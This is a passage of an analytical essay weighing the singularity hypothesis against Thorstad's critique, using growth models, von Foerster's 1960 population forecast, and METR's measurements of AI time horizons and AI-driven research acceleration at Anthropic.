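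Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy, far too high for this version to work. But the workforce can grow faster than technology if the economy spends output on expanding it. Suppose output is A × F, where F is the stock of workers and machines, and the economy turns a fixed share of output into more of them. F's growth rate is then proportional to A, so better technology makes the workforce grow faster, and a larger workforce improves technology. Together, the two equations give F a long-run growth exponent of 1 + λ/(1 + β). This is above 1 for any positive λ, and with λ = 1 and β = 3.4 it is about 1.23. Roodman found a similar instability in standard growth models once he let output fund technology as well as labour and capital.

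This result depends on the share of production that comes from inputs that cannot be increased, such as land. With the same λ and β, the exponent falls below 1 if that share is about 30 percent. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits therefore matter more to the argument than his point about ideas.

### The forecast for November 2026

Thorstad's counterexample is a population forecast. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that people who can communicate cooperate better as their numbers grow, so a larger population should grow faster. Their fit to about two thousand years of estimates gave the population N at date t as

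N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This corresponds to a p of about 2, as in Kremer's later work. The table compares the formula's values with the actual mid-year population for each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The 1960 and 2020 figures are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026). The 2000 figure is a United Nations estimate from *World population*, and the 2026 figure is a United Nations projection from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

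For decades the forecast looked too cautious. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the stated error on the date was five and a half years. That error is too small to explain the formula's failure. Moving the asymptote five and a half years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives 31 billion people in the middle of 2026.

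Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the original paper with von Foerster and says it was tongue-in-cheek. On Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before scarcity limited it, and his larger point was that past data mislead when a system can adapt. Thorstad uses the example to make a similar point.

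The adaptation came through smaller families. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. As societies became richer in the twentieth century, parents had fewer children, and the link between output and population broke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, by Roodman's figures, and is projected to be 0.83 percent in 2026. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this break explains why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, after thousands of years in which world growth accelerated.

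Defenders of explosive growth think AI would restore the link. An economy could turn extra output into more chips and run more AI workers on them, whereas it can't turn output directly into more people. The 1960 forecast failed because parents had reasons to want smaller families, but a company that profits from AI workers has a reason to build more. Something else might still break the link, since AI workers also need electricity, factories and governments that allow them to operate.

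Replacing the asymptote with a gentler curve doesn't make a forecast more reliable if no causal mechanism supports the curve. Yakovenko used such a curve to predict that world population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. According to FRED, the World Bank series he used had already reached 8.22 billion by mid-2025 and was rising by about 75 million a year. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

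### The exchange of May 2024

In the comments under Harris's post, Sevilla told Thorstad that standard models can produce hyperbolic growth. He said this requires an economy that can turn output into more AI workers, and that growth can then be hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns to research. He also said that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history.

Thorstad replied that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He said economists are discussing the economic version and generally regard it as a fringe view, so anyone who disagrees should publish in economics journals or defer to the literature. He called Sevilla's claim about history "deeply misleading". In his view, no one has seen sustained growth faster than exponential, and the economy has only moved from slower growth modes to faster ones.

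Economists' scepticism gives Thorstad some support, but less than he suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, guessed that most economists would simply reject the premise of human-level AI. If he is right, their scepticism doesn't support Thorstad's case, because Thorstad grants that premise. In a footnote to his paper, Thorstad also says that the weaker economic claims "merit serious consideration".

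Matthew Barnett denied that the economic and technological singularities are distinct. He pointed out that economists generally regard technological innovation as the main cause of long-run growth, and that the economist William Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" to mean the same thing as "technological singularity". But a shared cause doesn't make them the same event. Harris noted in the same thread that AI could take over most human work, and so raise output enormously, without being intelligent enough to overpower people.

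Greenblatt replied that moving from slower to faster growth sounds like acceleration. Roodman's figures would make it hard for Thorstad to insist that growth was constant within each phase. World output grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year from 1820 to 2000 and 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019, all within the industrial phase.

Thorstad's reply is also hard to reconcile with his own paper, where he writes that world population grew "exponentially or even hyperbolically" for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth averaged 1.2 percent a year over that period, well below the 1968 peak, so the rate did rise. He could answer that he was speaking to Sevilla only about the economy, or that seventy-five years is too short to count as sustained. But many advocates expect an intelligence explosion to take far less time than that, so a standard that excludes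 the population boom as too short would also exclude their forecasts.

### From output to intelligence

World output has risen about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE. There are now roughly 1,900 times as many people, and each produces about 24 times as much, with better tools and knowledge but much the same brain. The record is thus a precedent for accelerating growth over more than four orders of magnitude of output, but not for even a tenfold rise in intelligence.

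Recent models of AI have the same gap. Ord points out that in many of them, A stands for how efficiently AI systems use computing power. The equation then describes a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware does the work of more and more researchers, who are not necessarily more intelligent. The commenter under Kruus's post thought this would be enough for practical purposes, because AI would still supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. That may be right about the danger, but it is again a milder claim.

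Economic history can still raise the prior for the stronger claim. Suppose AI becomes able to do most human work. For illustration, someone impressed by the long record might give a 30 percent chance that output then accelerates through several more doublings, and a 20 percent chance that machine intelligence rises by orders of magnitude if that happens. This route alone gives the singularity hypothesis a probability of 6 percent, sixty times the 1 in 1,000 prior that seems fair for an ordinary growth process. The record of output over twelve thousand years can support the 30 percent estimate, but the 20 percent estimate has to come from evidence about AI research itself.

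## Evidence from AI research

The main academic reply to Thorstad is *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group. They use data on machine learning and their own mathematical model to argue that the strong growth Thorstad doubts is plausible. They also separate a weak singularity hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is easier to support and nearly as worrying.

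### Returns to software research

The first strategy depends on the returns ratio r = λ/β, which determines whether growth accelerates once AI does its own research. If the effort behind a technology grows by a constant percentage each year, the technology eventually improves at r times that rate. For semiconductors, r was about 5, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures.

Software seems to be much closer to the threshold of 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took figures from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. In a draft of their paper, they put r at 1.51 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. A commenter found a central estimate of 1.077 in the survey, and also noticed that a misplaced decimal point in the draft made a 90 percent interval start at 0.082 instead of running from 0.82 to 2.42. Kirk-Giannini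 accepted the correction to the interval and said he had meant to use the survey's simpler estimates, because he thought they depended less on the choice of model.

An interval from 0.82 to 2.42 is compatible with both acceleration and slowdown. The estimates also come from years when programmers had increasing computing power. If some of the progress came from better hardware, r for research effort alone is lower than estimated.

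The estimates describe human researchers, so applying them to AI requires another assumption. By default, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The same commenter objected that two copies of one AI are not worth two different researchers, since each new person brings new ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whom a company can duplicate at will. Her copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as people do. A company that hires instead has to draw on a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits are worse on average. The commenter granted that the first few copies would be worth having, but predicted that a company staffed entirely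 by Avas would have all of her blind spots.

How much this matters depends on r. Suppose the useful number of AI researchers is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 is the default. The growth exponent becomes p = 1 + γλ − β, so growth accelerates only if γ is above 1/r. At r = 1.077, γ has to exceed 0.93, so even mild groupthink would prevent acceleration. At r = 2.42, γ only has to exceed 0.41. Because nobody has measured γ, the software data favour sustained acceleration only slightly. They do show that it isn't far-fetched, which Chalmers's story about Turing could not show.

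### The retreat to a weaker claim

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's other strategy doesn't need r to be above 1. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, conceding that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable" but maintaining that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety.

In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview with Haimes, Thorstad criticized a "weak" singularity hypothesis that had spread online, in which AI progresses without accelerating and only to the human level. He said its promoters cite nobody for the definition, and accused them of using the word "weak" to back away from what earlier advocates had claimed.

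Thorstad is right that the definition in Eden and colleagues' anthology requires accelerating growth. But Chalmers's 2010 argument needed only steady growth, so a version without hyperbolic growth is not new. The charge of backing out also doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini and Davidson well, because they defend the strong version too. Thorstad's better point is that a new claim needs its own discussion, and a good place to start is how much difference acceleration makes.

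Suppose the first doubling of some AI capability takes one year. Under the growth equation, a thousandfold rise then takes

(1 − 1000^(1−p)) / (1 − 2^(1−p)) years

or about 10 years at p = 1, where the formula doesn't apply. The table gives the result for several values of r, with λ and γ both set to 1.

| r | p | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.78 | 21.6 |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 13.9 |
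| 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1.077 | 1.07 | 8.1 |
| 1.33 | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| 2.42 | 1.59 | 2.9 |

At p = 1.25 growth is hyperbolic, and the tenth doubling takes two and a half months. At p = 0.9 growth is slower than exponential, and the tenth doubling takes almost two years. Yet both curves complete the thousandfold rise, less than nine years apart. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as p. If the first doubling at p = 0.9 takes four months instead of a year, that curve completes the rise in 4.6 years, sooner than the hyperbolic curve with a one-year first doubling.

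A one-time jump in the speed of research can therefore have almost the same result as sustained acceleration, at least if diminishing returns are mild. This is a good reason to take the weak version seriously, but it isn't enough to defend the strong version.

Growth can be very fast even before AI takes over the research. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: hardware performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, or a thousandfold in three years. They don't know whether capabilities will keep pace with effective compute or rise by only a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Citing Thorstad, they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption,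 but they don't rule it out, because nobody knows at what point friction would slow AI research.

### Why an asymptote is hard to reach

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the strongest growth claim harder to believe. Improvement comes in rounds, although the usual equations treat it as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A better method of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

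Ord proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the lengths of all the rounds of improvement have a finite sum and capability rises without limit over those rounds. If round n takes 1/2^n years, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and even a fixed gain per round is enough for an asymptote. But if every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and their total gain is finite however quickly the gains grow.

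Growth without an asymptote can still be faster than exponential. The rule dA/dt = A² produces a hyperbola in continuous time. If A instead rises by A² once per round, and every round takes equally long, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Doubly exponential growth also occurs in continuous time under dA/dt = A log A, which could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Thorstad's phrase "exponential or hyperbolic growth" leaves out this class, which Ord thinks is the default once we take rounds into account.

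Ord still thinks a hyperbolic model could fit an intelligence explosion for a while, over a very large range of capability. In a scenario he finds plausible, AI first shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at machine speed and eventually levels off. In Thorstad's terms, growth is accelerating for a time and then merely accelerated. Growth in the first phase fits both hypotheses, so evidence from that phase can hardly distinguish them.

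Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish that an asymptote is coming, because that depends on the whole curve. This strengthens Thorstad's complaint about local evidence. The complaint is much weaker against a thousandfold rise, because that covers a finite range and people may be able to measure a good part of it as it happens.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

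METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. That is about 11 doublings, or roughly a 2,000-fold increase. Growth has since accelerated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Advocates therefore have the consistently exponential measure of performance that Thorstad asked for.

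METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for.

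A longer time horizon, like a higher chess rating, need not mean proportionally more intelligence. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) makes the same point about every measure of AI capability. Ord worries more specifically that a time horizon resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a machine stops failing. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR sets, but it could still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity. Even a vertical asymptote in this measure would therefore not be a singularity in intelligence.

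The long trend at a constant rate is weak evidence about self-improvement because people did nearly all the research behind it, but the recent change in the rate is more informative. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon doubled two to three times between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so under the growth equation the fall from 185 to 135 days corresponds to a p of about 1.2.

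A one-time cause could explain the same fall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fall to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Companies had greatly increased the share of their computing power used for this training, but that share can't keep rising forever. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

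So far growth has not slowed, but it doesn't seem to have sped up much either. The post put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as in November. At p = 1.2, a doubling time of 3.6 months at the start of the year would have shrunk to about 2.4 months by then. A trend line fitted over many months would have shown only part of that change, so this is weak evidence for a jump to a new exponential over continuing acceleration.

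### The speed-up at Anthropic

Time horizons don't show who or what is responsible for the progress. The best source on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

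Other reasonable analysis choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If we split the 1.9-fold increase in pace accordingly, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several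 plausible interpretations.

This is the first good evidence that the feedback loop is running at a leading company, and Thorstad had nothing like it when he wrote. But comparing two periods shows only that the growth rate rose, not that it will keep rising. Suppose a speed-up like this is certain if acceleration will be sustained, and 40 percent likely if AI gives research only a one-time boost. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises a prior of 5 percent to about 12 percent, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 0.25 percent. We also can't multiply in a second ratio for the time horizons as if the two were independent, because both measurements rely heavily on tasks with clear answers, and both may include Anthropic's models.

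### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures. These lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Much research requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this in METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

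If such work stays at human speed, it limits the total gain. Suppose it takes up 20 percent of the time in each round of AI research. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go at most five times faster. The hypothesis of merely accelerated growth predicts this kind of large, one-time speed-up. For acceleration to continue, AI has to keep getting better at judgement too. The models' failures in METR's tests are evidence that they haven't reached that point, but don't show how long it will take.

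Horizons on real work also look much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant gap would be weak evidence against fast growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate the growth rate as well as the level, and the case for acceleration loses some of its best evidence, though four months at one company is too short a record to settle the question.
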